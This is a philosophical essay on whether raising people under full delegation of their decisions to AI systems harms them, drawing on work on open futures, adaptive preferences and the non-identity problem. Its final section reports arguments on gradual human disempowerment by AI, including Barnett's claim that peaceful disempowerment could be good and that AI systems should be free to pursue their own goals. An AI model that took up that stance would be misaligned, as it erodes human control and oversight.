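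Mills's criticism is less effective against the complaint that Cleo never learned to choose. A child brought up to play the violin can give it up at eighteen, and a child brought up in a faith can leave it, though sometimes at great personal loss. A child steered towards one way of life can still reject it later if she has learned to make decisions. But Mills's point about depth can also help Cleo's defenders, who may say that Cleo has gone further into what she does because she never had to wonder whether to do something else.

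It is often hard to tell which interventions close a child's future. *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006) says that philosophers are far from agreeing on whether cloning or genetically selecting a child could threaten her autonomy. Full delegation is an easier case because it prevents a child from exercising autonomy at any age. The harder question is whether she has a right to exercise it, as Feinberg's principle assumes.

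### Difference without misfortune

Talk of unrealized potential can reflect prejudice. People without disabilities have often assumed that disabled people must be unfortunate, and have been slow to believe those who say otherwise. Readers who feel sorry for Cleo may be making the same mistake.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disability is a mere difference, comparable to being gay. On this view, it makes some things harder or impossible and may bring other valuable things, but it doesn't by itself make a person worse off overall. Much of what is bad about it comes from how society treats disabled people. Barnes relies heavily on what disabled people say about their own lives and thinks philosophers have been too ready to explain this testimony away. Masny's theory gives potential great importance, but he finds the book's argument compelling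 and agrees that people greatly overstate the effect of many physical disabilities on well-being.

Cleo's defenders can describe her in the same terms. She gets things done differently from Ada and can't do some things Ada could, but in return she may have gained ease and more attention to give other people. Like the deaf people of Martha's Vineyard, she lives in a society that suits her. On the mere-difference view, critics can still say that Cleo suffers a pro tanto harm, but they can't infer from this that her life is worse than Ada's.

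But Barnes limits the argument to physical disability, and it may not extend to Cleo, because disabled people who reject pity often point to lives they run themselves. Since the 1960s, activists in the independent living movement have demanded that disabled people control where they live, who helps them and when they get up in the morning. Many of the activists needed a great deal of help and didn't object to receiving it, but they did object to institutions that provided care and made all the decisions. By their standard, someone who needs an assistant to get dressed but chooses the clothes is more independent than Cleo, who dresses herself in clothes the systems have chosen.

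## What it shows that people are glad of how they were raised

The fifth reason to think Cleo is unharmed is that she is glad of her upbringing, and nobody is better placed to judge it. This goes further than the claim that she doesn't mind, because she can think over everything Ada has told her and still say she wouldn't have wanted to grow up any other way. If a woman of thirty approves of what her parents did, it seems presumptuous for others to complain on her behalf.

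But she could prefer her life to the one she would otherwise have had even if her own was not better for her. Her defenders must claim that it was better for her, or at least no worse, and her preference supports that claim less than one might expect.

### How someone can reasonably be glad of a worse outcome

Elizabeth Harman (2009) analyses preferences of this kind in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. She begins with an everyday choice between working on a paper and going to a film. The reasoning is that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, so she should work. By "glad" she means that she will prefer, overall, what happened to what would have happened otherwise, not that she will feel happy.

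This reasoning has the same form as some bad arguments. Suppose parents can have their baby's deafness cured. They know that if they don't, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult whose friendships, interests and strengths owe a great deal to his deafness. They will love him as he is and will not wish he had become someone utterly different, so they will be glad they left him deaf. They conclude that they should leave him deaf. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can argue in the same way that she should conceive now, because she would love the child and never wish it away, but hardly anyone accepts that conclusion.

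Harman suggests that these arguments rely on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge values.

A similar principle is plausible for beliefs. If you know that you will have better information tomorrow and will then think a bridge unsafe, you should think it unsafe today. Beliefs should be true, and whether the bridge is safe doesn't depend on who is judging it. Harman argues that preferences have no such fixed standard, because what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves and who she has become. The teenage mother, now grown up, can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still reasonably not wish that she had, because she loves her son. At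 fourteen she had no son to love, so she would have had no reason for the same preference.

People who regard deafness as a mere difference will reject Harman's assumption that being deaf is considerably worse than being able to hear. But her diagnosis depends only on the claim that the parents' future gladness doesn't oblige them to leave their son deaf.

The deaf boy is a better model for Cleo than the teenager's child because he, like Cleo, exists whatever his parents decide. Her closest friends are people the systems introduced her to. Her calm, which everyone likes about her, probably comes from never having had to live with a bad decision. With another upbringing she would have had different friends and perhaps a shorter temper, and she can reasonably prefer the life she had. That preference would be just as reasonable even if the other life would have been much better for her.

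### Gladness on both sides

If the fourteen-year-old waits, she will have a different child in her twenties, love him and be glad that she waited. By the same reasoning, then, she both should and should not conceive now. Likewise, if Cleo's parents had raised her to run her own life, she would probably be glad of that and might find it horrible to imagine AI systems choosing her friends. Anyone who could have predicted both reactions learns almost nothing from her actual reaction, just as we learn little from the silence of her generation.

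Her parents could still have gone wrong, even if she would be glad either way. The teenager will also be glad either way, and Harman still thinks it would be unreasonable for her to conceive now. Comparing how glad each choice would make someone doesn't settle the question either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth child would leave all of them considerably worse off, yet Mary would be far gladder of that child than of a prudent decision not to have one. If a survey found that Cleo's generation was gladder of its upbringing than Ada's was, this might similarly reflect stronger attachments rather than better lives.

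Harman also examines a general argument that some deaf adults make against curing deafness in babies. Adapted for parents considering full delegation, it goes as follows.

1. Adults who grew up under full delegation are glad that they did.
2. Their preference is reasonable.
3. So their parents should have had the same preference when they enrolled them.
4. There is nothing special about these families.
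5. So parents in general should prefer full delegation and choose it for their children.

The step from 2 to 3 fails. Cleo's preference is reasonable because delegation has shaped who she is, but it had not yet shaped her when her parents enrolled her as a baby. She could have grown up either way and come to value the result. The argument also doesn't depend on how good delegation is for children, so it would equally support any upbringing that changes people deeply enough, including a harsh one. Critics of delegation can't use this form of argument either, because the fact that people of Ada's generation are glad they learned to run their own lives is not enough alone to justify teaching their children to do the same.

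### Deciding for a child

Parents usually justify a decision by how the child will feel about it, not by how they will feel themselves. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) therefore considers the reasoning "You'll be glad I did it", which parents use to justify piano lessons. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended a version of it, describing parents' paternalism as a wager that their children will later recognize its wisdom. Cleo's parents seem to have won that wager.

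Howard's main counterexample comes from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old man from the Fratellini family of clowns explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. When he was a child, he said, his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and people now disapproved of such things. The father could have predicted his son's approval, but that would not have made breaking the boy's legs permissible.

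John Rawls drew a more sweeping conclusion from the case of a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to replace one of a patient's philosophical beliefs with another. He thought that even if the patient later endorsed both the new belief and the treatment, this would be irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. Howard agrees that the patient's approval doesn't justify the treatment if the only explanation for it is that the treatment caused it. But all our values have causes, and parents influence their children's values without asking them. Howard therefore gives later approval some weight if the person can support it with their own reasons.

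Howard proposes to predict the child's attitude under each option and to discount attitudes that are probably adaptive preferences, which the philosopher Jon Elster describes as preferences that people unconsciously adjust to a reduced set of options. If the father breaks his son's legs, the son's gladness may be adaptive, because the son can no longer do much else. If the father leaves them alone, the son will be glad of that too, and there is no similar reason to doubt his gladness, so the father is justified in leaving them alone. With the deaf baby, Howard thinks either attitude could be reasonable, so the parents have to decide on other grounds.

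Cleo's case is partly like each of these. The clown's father has to admit that he is narrowing his son's options, because he is raising the boy for one profession. Cleo's parents left nearly every occupation open to her but ruled out any life in which she makes the decisions, and a person who can't have such a life is better off not wanting it. Her gladness about her work and friends may be reliable, but her gladness about not deciding is hard to distinguish from making the best of her situation.

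The test's result also depends on what other families do. Suppose Cleo's parents had refused to enrol her when all her classmates' parents enrolled theirs. At thirty she might resent being the only one of her friends who had to find her own flat, especially if she had chosen badly. Howard's test would then favour delegation, because she would be glad of it and would regret the alternative. If she had grown up when Ada did and been the only delegated child, she might have regretted delegation, and the test would have favoured refusing it. Harman leaves open whether a reasonable aversion can make someone regret a choice that was better for her. If it can, as this example suggests, even being glad of one upbringing and regretting the other would not establish which was better.

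### When to believe what she says

This doesn't mean outsiders should ignore Cleo. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that we can learn from what people say about the value of their lives, even if we can't imagine living as they do. She describes a box that gives everyone who opens it an experience unlike anything they expected. If they all report that it was wonderful, don't seem deluded and appear to be living more fulfilling lives, someone who has never opened it can rationally decide to do so.

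However, the people in this example can compare their lives before and after opening the box, whereas Cleo grew up inside it. Harman acknowledges that each of us knows only our own life from the inside, and that people may talk down what they could not have or imagine it as better than it would have been.

Harman advises asking people for their reasons. Suppose Cleo says she is glad because a system caught a dangerous illness when she was nine. That is good evidence, because a child's health was already a reason for delegation when her parents enrolled her. But if she says that she would never have met her best friend otherwise, or that she can't see herself as someone who lies awake over a decision, she is expressing an attachment to the life and character she has. The attachment is reasonable, but it doesn't help us compare the two lives. If Cleo has thought about what was good and bad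 in each, Harman would give her judgement real weight, even if she is attached to her own life.

R. Jay Wallace's *Replies*, which answers critics of his book *The View from Here*, gives a related account of why people find it hard to wish their past undone. People who are deeply attached to a person or project affirm its existence, and Wallace argues that this commits them to affirming whatever was necessary for it to exist. He calls this tendency the affirmation dynamic. It rules out all-in regret, his term for a definite wish that things had gone otherwise, but people can still find the same events painful to look back on.

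Wallace developed the idea partly in response to Bernard Williams's discussion of a fictionalized Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in the South Seas. Williams argued that if Gauguin succeeds as an artist, he will be unable to regret the decision fundamentally, and that this justifies it after the fact. Wallace agrees that a successful Gauguin couldn't fundamentally regret the decision but denies that this justifies it. Similarly, Cleo may be unable to wish that her parents had chosen differently, but their choice could still have been bad.

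Wallace finds the dynamic disturbing because the people we love might not exist without some past catastrophe, so our attachments may commit us to affirming events that nobody could think worth affirming. The philosophers James Lenman and Karen Jones reply that we can love people without taking any position on whether the history behind them should have happened. Wallace grants that people could live this way but suspects that their attachments would be shallower. If he is right, Cleo's approval of her upbringing may simply follow from loving her friends, and if he is wrong, she can love them without approving of it. Either way, her love for them is not evidence that delegation was good for her.

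Cleo could also affirm her own upbringing without recommending it. Blumenthal-Barby's *The Impossibility of Regret* quotes Wallace, who finds "no inconsistency whatsoever" in being glad of one's own disability while choosing that one's children not have it. This suggests asking Cleo instead whether she would choose full delegation for a newborn she has no connection with. Her attachment to her own friends and character would then matter less. The values she grew up with would still affect her answer, but a "no" would be striking. Blumenthal-Barby doubts that the right choice is as clear for disability as for the teenage mother, and it is no clearer for Cleo.

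Preferring to leave decisions to the systems may also be good for Cleo now, even if acquiring that preference was bad for her. When she was five, it could have stopped her from practising at an age when she would have learned easily. Now that she is thirty and her upbringing has transformed her, the same preference spares her from longing for a life she is badly prepared for. A friend could therefore hope that she keeps it and still be sorry that she acquired it. The preference is useful to her partly because she has so few alternatives, so its usefulness now does not excuse whoever removed them.

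### Plastic trees

Cleo's parents and the systems formed her tastes as well as her circumstances. A debate about artificial trees in the 1970s raised the same problem for whole generations. Los Angeles County had begun installing more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs along a boulevard because a new culvert had left too little soil for real ones. Martin Krieger argued in *What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?* (*Science*, 1973) that people learn to want rare environments, so society could teach them to want ones that were likely to be cheap. He also argued that plastic trees could give most people the feeling of experiencing nature.

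The legal scholar Laurence Tribe replied in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, first published in 1974. He thought Krieger had followed the usual way of making environmental policy. If the aim is only to satisfy people's wants, and after suitable education real trees would serve no want better than plastic ones, there is no reason to prefer real trees. Yet people still resist this conclusion. Tribe explains their resistance by arguing that major environmental choices "significantly shape and do not merely implement" a society's values. He compares analysts who forget this to a marksman who ignores the link between his arm and a moving target.

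A planner who measures success only by satisfaction can succeed by giving people what they want or by raising them to want what is available. The second method is often easier. Mitelut and colleagues had a similar fear about AI systems, that they would simplify people's intentions in order to satisfy them. If full delegation taught Cleo to want a life that the systems could easily provide, her satisfaction shows that the teaching worked.

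In *On Preserving the Natural Environment* (1974), the philosopher Mark Sagoff answered Tribe and traced Krieger's reasoning to the idea that demand for unique or scarce things makes them valuable. If demand creates value and society can redirect demand, plastic trees can replace redwoods. The same reasoning applies to people not yet born, whose tastes will depend on the world they inherit. They may be happy with whichever trees they grow up among, plastic or redwood, so we can't choose between the two worlds by predicting that their inhabitants will like them.

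Legal Planet's *Plastic Trees Revisited* (2009) describes the dispute as one over whether nature has any value besides its usefulness to people. Tribe thought it did, and proposed recognizing rights in natural objects. His argument does not help Cleo's critics much. A redwood exists apart from anyone's wishes, so someone might owe it something, but agency exists only in the people who have it. So if Cleo's lack of agency matters, it presumably matters for her sake.

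Tribe's remarks about freedom are more useful to them. He writes that "to be free is to choose what we shall want", and he asks whether we want our children to live in a plastic world and enjoy it. By his definition, the generation that chose delegation used its freedom to decide what its children would want, and left them very little freedom of their own. But nobody chooses all of their own wants. Ada's parents and teachers taught her to value independence, and Tribe himself thinks that people need principles they regard as external to their choices.

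### Whether it matters who formed the preference

Suppose Cleo has a friend who was placid from birth and would have let others decide for her under any upbringing. Both women now prefer to delegate their decisions, and their lives are equally pleasant. If only the content of a preference affects well-being, delegation is equally good for both. Many people will feel that Cleo is less lucky, because someone instilled in her a preference that her friend had by nature.

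I don't think this feeling shows that a preference is worse for someone just because others formed it. If it did, Ada's love of independence would be bad for her too. A better explanation for the feeling is that Cleo could easily have wanted something else, so we wonder what she might have become, whereas her friend would have been much the same.

How a preference came about affects how much we can learn from it. In Krieger's proposal, planners would give people tastes that cost little to satisfy, so we could learn about costs from those tastes, but little about which trees were better. The systems may likewise have encouraged whatever tastes were easiest to satisfy in Cleo. If they instead noticed what suited her and encouraged that, her gladness is better evidence. Even requiring that a person's good be able to engage her gives limited protection, because whoever forms her tastes can largely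 determine what engages her.

Ada's parents did not choose her values by an ideal method either. They probably taught her independence because a girl who lacked it would have struggled. But a preference formed by other people becomes more credible if it survives experiences that could have changed it, and Ada's survived many. She lost money on a shop, for example, lived with the consequences and could have decided that running her own life was overrated. Cleo's preference for delegation has never faced a comparable test, because the systems adjust her life before she has any reason to complain.

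### What a trial could tell her

Cleo could test this by running her own life for a while and comparing it with her old one. After a month, she would mostly learn that she is bad at it, as anyone is at something new. Several years would be fairer, but people tend to value whatever they have spent years on, so if she then preferred her new life, Harman's doubts would apply to that preference too. Her detailed account of both lives, such as whether choosing her own work made it more absorbing or only more worrying, would therefore be more useful than whether she was glad she had tried.

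Even a long trial could not give Cleo the upbringing her parents turned down, a childhood of small decisions, most of them harmless. Someone who learns a language at thirty may speak it well but still not know what it is like to grow up speaking it. Cleo would make her first serious decisions with an adult's habits and an adult's fear of looking foolish.

She would also find it hard to begin the trial. If the systems recommended and arranged it, they might keep her from any mistake serious enough to teach her much. If she insisted on it against their advice, she would already be exercising some of the agency the trial was meant to introduce. A trial could start with small decisions she could reverse, but the decisions that most shaped Ada's life, such as marrying and leaving her trade, were hard to reverse.

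Other people's experience could tell Cleo part of what her own can't. Researchers could interview people who moved out of full delegation at different ages and people who moved into it, and ask what each group missed. Someone who left at eight would remember little of delegation, and someone who left at twenty would know little about growing up with agency, so neither could settle the matter alone. But if both kept mentioning the same gains or losses, Cleo would have better grounds for judging her own upbringing. Nobody her age lives differently, so she would have to rely on older people or on another society.

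In the milder version of Cleo's case, she can take over her decisions from the AI whenever she likes, so her approval of how she was raised can't simply be a way of coping with having no choice. Her approval would count for more if she had once made her own decisions for a year or two, made a serious mistake, put it right, and then handed the decisions back to the AI.

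## Later generations who would not otherwise have existed

The sixth reason to think people are unharmed applies only to those who owe their existence to delegation. Suppose that Cleo was born in 2040, the year her society began raising all its children under full delegation, and that her granddaughter Dora was born in 2090. The AI systems brought Dora's parents together, so without the change in 2040 she would never have existed. Dora has a good life. A defender of delegation can argue that it did not make her worse off, because there was no freer life she could have had instead.

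### How a social change alters who is born

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, starts from the fact that each person grew from one particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a child a month later instead, that child would have been someone else. So anything that affects who has children together, or just when, also affects who is born, and the effect spreads with each generation. Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. More recently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, the European Commission found that the European student exchange programme Erasmus may have led to more than a million births.

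In Parfit's main example, Depletion, a community chooses to use up certain resources instead of conserving them. Life is slightly better for two centuries and then, for many centuries, much worse than it would have been under conservation. By then everyone alive owes their existence to the choice and still has a life worth living, so the choice is worse for nobody who ever lives. Parfit nevertheless thinks such a large fall in the quality of life must count against the choice, and most people who consider the case agree. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining why it counts against the choice when nobody is worse off.

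Parfit assumes that it takes one or two centuries before everyone alive is someone who would not otherwise have been born. By that estimate, some people born in 2090 would have existed without delegation. But systems that choose people's schools, jobs and homes would influence almost every meeting between future parents, and Parfit notes that delaying conception by a few seconds almost certainly means a different sperm. Like Dora, most of her generation would probably not have existed without delegation.

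### The same impairment before and after conception

*Wrongful Life* (McMahan 2001) describes two cases that show what difference this makes. In the Preconception Case, a couple ask a physician to screen them for a genetic defect. The physician carelessly tells them there is no risk, and they conceive a child with a moderately severe cognitive impairment. If the physician had tested them properly, doctors would have corrected the defect in a single sperm and used it to fertilize an egg in the laboratory, which would almost certainly have produced a different child. In the Prenatal Case, a physician carelessly prescribes a drug to a woman who is eight months pregnant. The drug damages the fetus's brain, and the child grows up with a similar impairment. If the physician had been careful, the same child would have had no impairment.

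In both cases, an impaired child is born when an unimpaired one could have been, but the carelessness made only the child in the Prenatal Case worse off. That child could reasonably think, "It could have been better for me", which McMahan calls a bitter reflection. The child in the Preconception Case could only think, "A better-off person might have existed instead of me." Nearly everyone could believe this about themselves, and McMahan doesn't find it disturbing.

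### From 2040 to 2090

Cleo is like the child in the Prenatal Case because she already existed when her parents enrolled her. Dora's position depends on which choice she complains about.

| Year | What happens | Who would have existed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Cleo's parents enrol her as a baby | Cleo |
| 2040 | Society adopts full delegation | Cleo, but not Dora |
| 2093 | The systems make three-year-old Dora's choices for her | Dora |

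The social change of 2040 did not make Dora worse off, because she would not have existed without it, but it did not settle how she would be raised. At three she wants to put on her own shoes, and a system puts them on for her. Because she already exists, we can compare her life with the one she would have had if the adults around her had let her practise. The same is true of the thousands of similar choices that follow. She may owe the systems thanks for introducing her parents, but that gives them no more right to run her childhood than a matchmaker would have.

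Parfit gives the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. Suppose that this person also changed who was born, so that the child would not otherwise have existed. Leaving the glass was then not worse for her overall. But if a walker saw the glass on the morning she was hurt and left it there, that was worse for her, because she already existed and would otherwise have been unhurt. Dora also already exists while she is being raised, so the choices of whoever raises her can be worse for her in the same way.

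McMahan believes that a person begins to exist only when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, between about the 20th and 28th weeks of pregnancy. McMahan's longer draft, *Wrongful Life* (1997), therefore suggests that severe damage to an early embryo might replace one person with another instead of injuring anyone. Even on this view, Dora's identity was fixed long before her upbringing began. The problem would apply fully only if the systems had selected an embryo with no potential for agency. Dora would then be like the child in the Preconception Case.

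Gosseries (2024), in *What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, discusses a general strategy of this kind, which relies on the overlap between generations. It narrows the non-identity problem, but it only covers duties toward generations that overlap with our own. Someone who died in 2070 was never alive at the same time as Dora. Gheaus and Meijers (2025), in *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap?*, think that arguments from overlap can justify more than Gosseries allows. One could try to extend the argument to Dora through a chain of duties, in which each generation owes its children the ability to run their lives and to teach their own children to do so. Every duty in the chain would hold between people who are alive at the same time. But the chain breaks once a generation fails to pass the ability on, because its children, like Cleo, can't teach what they never learned.

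### When nobody alive can choose otherwise

By 2090 there may be no adult left who has ever run their own life. Dora's parents did not really choose her upbringing, since they have never made such a big decision. Suppose also that nobody can now change the AI systems, and that the systems won't change themselves. Then the last people who could have prevented Dora's upbringing were those alive in 2040, and if they had done so, she would never have existed.

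Dora may still suffer harm even if nobody inflicted it, as when a falling boulder injures someone. But it is harder to say what her life should be compared with. Nothing anyone could do in 2090 would give her more agency, and the choice that would have spared her generation this upbringing would have led to different people being born.

One response is to use a non-comparative account of harm. If 5 points of agency fall below a fixed standard, Dora is harmed whatever the alternatives were. This avoids the non-identity problem, but the doubts about where to put the threshold remain, and McMahan adds others. In one variant of the Preconception Case, a physician's carelessness leads to a child with an IQ of 90, when proper screening would have led to a different child with an IQ of 150. The carelessness seems objectionable on much the same ground as in the original case, but a threshold can't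 explain why, because an IQ of 90 is not a harmed condition. Likewise, if 5 points are enough for a life among reliable systems, a threshold gives no reason to regret that a freer generation never existed.

McMahan also imagines a couple who could only have children with a certain impairment. Most people think the couple may have a child if its life would be worth living. This view is hard to reconcile with an account of harm that ignores alternatives, because such an account counts the impairment as a harm even though the couple could not have had a child without it. Dora's parents were in a similar position, since any child of theirs would have grown up unable to run her own life. It is hard to believe that they should therefore have remained childless.

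The critic would have a stronger complaint if Dora's life were not worth living. McMahan considers whether a person could enjoy a life that is objectively not worth living. He quotes the philosopher Loren Lomasky, who thought it would be a very grave misfortune "to grow in bulk without simultaneously growing in the capacity to conceptualize ends", which comes close to describing Dora. But McMahan finds almost no plausible examples of such lives, and notes that we readily accept that animals with very limited capacities can have lives worth living. Dora is an unlikely example because she has friends, interests and a good deal of knowledge.

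### Gardner's comparison

In *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, Molly Gardner rejects the non-comparative account but still thinks harm can solve the problem. In one of her cases, Barbara wants sympathy, so she selects an embryo with a gene for poor health. The embryo becomes Billy, whose life is worth living. If Barbara had chosen differently, Billy would not have existed, so on the counterfactual account she did not harm him.

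Gardner thinks this compares Billy's life with the wrong alternative. On Gardner's existence account, a condition harms a person if it is the kind of thing that can be good or bad for her in itself and she would be better off in some respect if she existed without it. We should therefore compare Billy's life with one in which he exists in good health, perhaps because doctors have cured him, and not with a world in which Barbara chose another embryo. Gardner argues that people already think this way about cystic fibrosis. They compare a patient's life with one in which she can breathe easily and eat what she likes, and it doesn't matter to them that she would not have existed if her parents had never conceived her.

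Dora would have more agency if she existed and had learned to run her life. If agency is good in itself, her lack of it is a harm on Gardner's account, and the people of 2040 harmed her if they caused it. Gardner's account also applies to the original decision, unlike the comparison with how she could have been raised.

However, the account implies that harms are almost everywhere. Gardner would be better off with telekinetic powers, and accepts that lacking them is a harm. Lacking wings is also a harm on this account, although the distinction between a deprivation and a mere absence was meant to exclude it. To keep such harms from mattering much, Gardner adds that the more inevitable a harm is, the weaker the reason against causing it. A harm is more inevitable the more the world would have to differ for it not to occur. A world with telekinesis would be very unlike ours, whereas in 2040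 a child needed only some patient adults to learn to make decisions.

If nobody in 2090 can teach Dora, however, her lack of agency is much less avoidable, and the reason against causing it is weaker. It would be strange if a generation could weaken the case against harming its descendants by making the harm harder to escape. Gardner could answer that a small change to history would have preserved a few competent teachers, so the harm was never as inevitable as it looks from 2090. Even so, Dora's complaint would be weaker than Cleo's. *Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?*, which discusses pollution, reaches a similar conclusion about revised notions of harm in general. It argues that these notions solve the problem only partly, because they imply weaker reasons not to pollute than most people think we have.

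### Duties that do not rest on harm

Gosseries prefers to explain duties to future people without relying on harm. If people can be wronged without being harmed, as when the neighbour reads Cleo's letters, a generation could owe its successors a fair share of something and wrong them by leaving less, even if nobody ends up worse off than she would have been. The duty would be to whoever comes next, so it would not matter that the generation's choice affects who that is.

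It is less clear how much agency such a duty would require people to leave. Gosseries contrasts standards that require a generation to leave as much as it inherited with standards that require it to leave what people need for a decent life. If the people of 2040 had inherited about 40 points of agency each and left 5, as in the figures used earlier, they left far too little by the inheritance standard but may have left enough by the standard of need.

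Parfit denies that people have a right to a share of any particular resource. He argues that if we use up a resource but invent technology that gives our successors the same range of opportunities without it, we have done nothing objectionable. Defenders of delegation can say that AI systems are this kind of technology, since they get people the homes, work and friends that they used to get by exercising agency. This reasoning works for oil, because people want oil only for what it does, but it fails for agency if directing one's own life is itself part of living well.

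The people of 2040 also cannot reduce what they owe their successors by changing what those successors want. Gosseries considers whether teaching children frugal preferences entitles a generation to leave them a poorer world, and concludes that it does not. Similarly, even if Dora were raised not to want agency, someone may still have owed it to her.

Gheaus and Meijers warn that separating justice from harm has serious theoretical drawbacks. Basing the duty on future people's rights is also difficult, because those people might waive their rights. Parfit recalls a British politician who welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. A middle-aged man born when his mother was 14 wrote angrily to *The Times* in response. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit thinks this man could waive any right to a better start, which would undermine the objection that his mother violated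 it.

Dora might waive her right just as readily. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can have a legitimate complaint about how she came into existence without wishing she had never existed. Waiving a right is also a decision, and Dora has had very little practice making decisions.

### A future that is worse for nobody

Parfit's own solution is partly impersonal. He proposes that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse, whether or not they are the same people.

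Parfit supports this with a choice between two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women and treat a condition that would otherwise impair their children. The other would test women before conception and advise those with a different, temporary condition to wait two months. Each would mean 1,000 fewer children a year with the same impairment, but there is money for only one. Cancelling the pregnancy tests would be worse for particular children, while cancelling the tests before conception would be worse for none, because the parents would have had different children if they had waited. Parfit considers the programmes equally worthwhile. If he is right, the fact that Dora owes her existence to the change of 2040 does not weaken the case against it.

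McMahan accepts the impersonal reason but doubts that it explains everything. The physician in the Prenatal Case owes the injured child compensation, which would be hard to explain if the only objection were that the world contained less good. On McMahan's Encompassing Account, the objection in the Prenatal Case is that the child is worse off, while the objection in the Preconception Case is impersonal and may be somewhat weaker. This account fits the timeline well. The way the systems treat Dora in 2093 is objectionable because it is worse for her, and the decision of 2040 is objectionable because a better-off generation could have lived instead.

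Both objections assume that agency matters enough to make a generation raised under delegation worse off than the one that would have lived instead. By the same figures, this is true if agency has as much weight as comfort. If agency has half the weight, the delegated generation is slightly better off, and Parfit's principle favours delegation. Delegation could also change the number of births, and then the principle doesn't apply. Parfit hoped that someone would find a wider theory to cover such cases. McMahan suspects that any purely impersonal theory would imply that failing to create a happy person is at least as bad as failing to save someone's life.

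In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes an extreme impersonal loss, an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". The entry on dystopia on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says Ord distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants, dystopias that some people force on the rest, and desired dystopias, which most of their inhabitants want. Its example of a desired dystopia, from Nick Bostrom, is a technologically advanced society that has replaced all conscious beings with machines that feel nothing but might insist that their lives were worth living.

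Dora's world is certainly desired, and it may be locked in, since its inhabitants neither want to leave nor know how. Whether it is a dystopia is much more doubtful. Unlike Bostrom's machines, its inhabitants are conscious, and they have friendship, knowledge and pleasure, so their world probably has more than a little value unless nearly all value depends on agency. According to the EA Forum entry, a classical utilitarian might call a permanently comfortable world a dystopia if it fell far enough short of the happiness possible. But a world of people who ran their own lives could fall short in the same way.

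### The decline of the aristocracy

In January 2025, Matthew Barnett argued in an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues that peaceful human disempowerment could be good from an impartial standpoint. He compared it to the aristocracy's loss of influence as a result of the Industrial Revolution, which few people think was bad. Most other people gained, and individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, because economies can grow. Barnett thinks that AI systems may also have interests that matter morally, and that people and AI systems could both benefit from trade. In an earlier comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he had no objection to a future in which humans receive less than 1% of the world's income but have a high absolute standard of living.

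In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who wrote the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit and others, sees a warning in the same history. English aristocrats mostly missed out on the new wealth despite owning the land and having the political connections, and kings became figureheads. Barnett and Duvenaud could both be right, because a group can get richer while its share of wealth and power shrinks.

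Neither point is about personal agency. An earl in 1900 had less influence over his country than his great-grandfather had, but he still decided whom to marry and whether to sell his land. Amish farmers have almost no say in the direction of the United States, but they run their own farms. Conversely, if a small human council directed all the AI systems and everyone else lived like Cleo, humanity would keep its power but nearly everyone would lose their agency.

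*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) calls these losses disenfranchisement and incapacitation. Humanity suffers disenfranchisement if people no longer influence the course of civilization, and people suffer incapacitation if they lose the capacity to build flourishing lives. The aristocracy's decline is a precedent for disenfranchisement. Cleo and Dora are closer to incapacitation, but they are unusual examples because their lives go well in most respects and they lack only the capacity to build such lives themselves.

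*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another reply to the paper, suggests that handing decisions to AI with the right goals could increase people's effective control, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. That may be true of running an economy, but Dora would control her life only in the way that a passenger with an excellent driver controls a journey to a destination she did not choose.

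Barnett also compares AI systems to children. Most people think it is good for children to grow up, become independent and pursue their own goals, and Barnett thinks AI systems should be free to do the same, as long as they act peacefully and lawfully. That principle counts against Dora's upbringing, because full delegation stops her from becoming independent.
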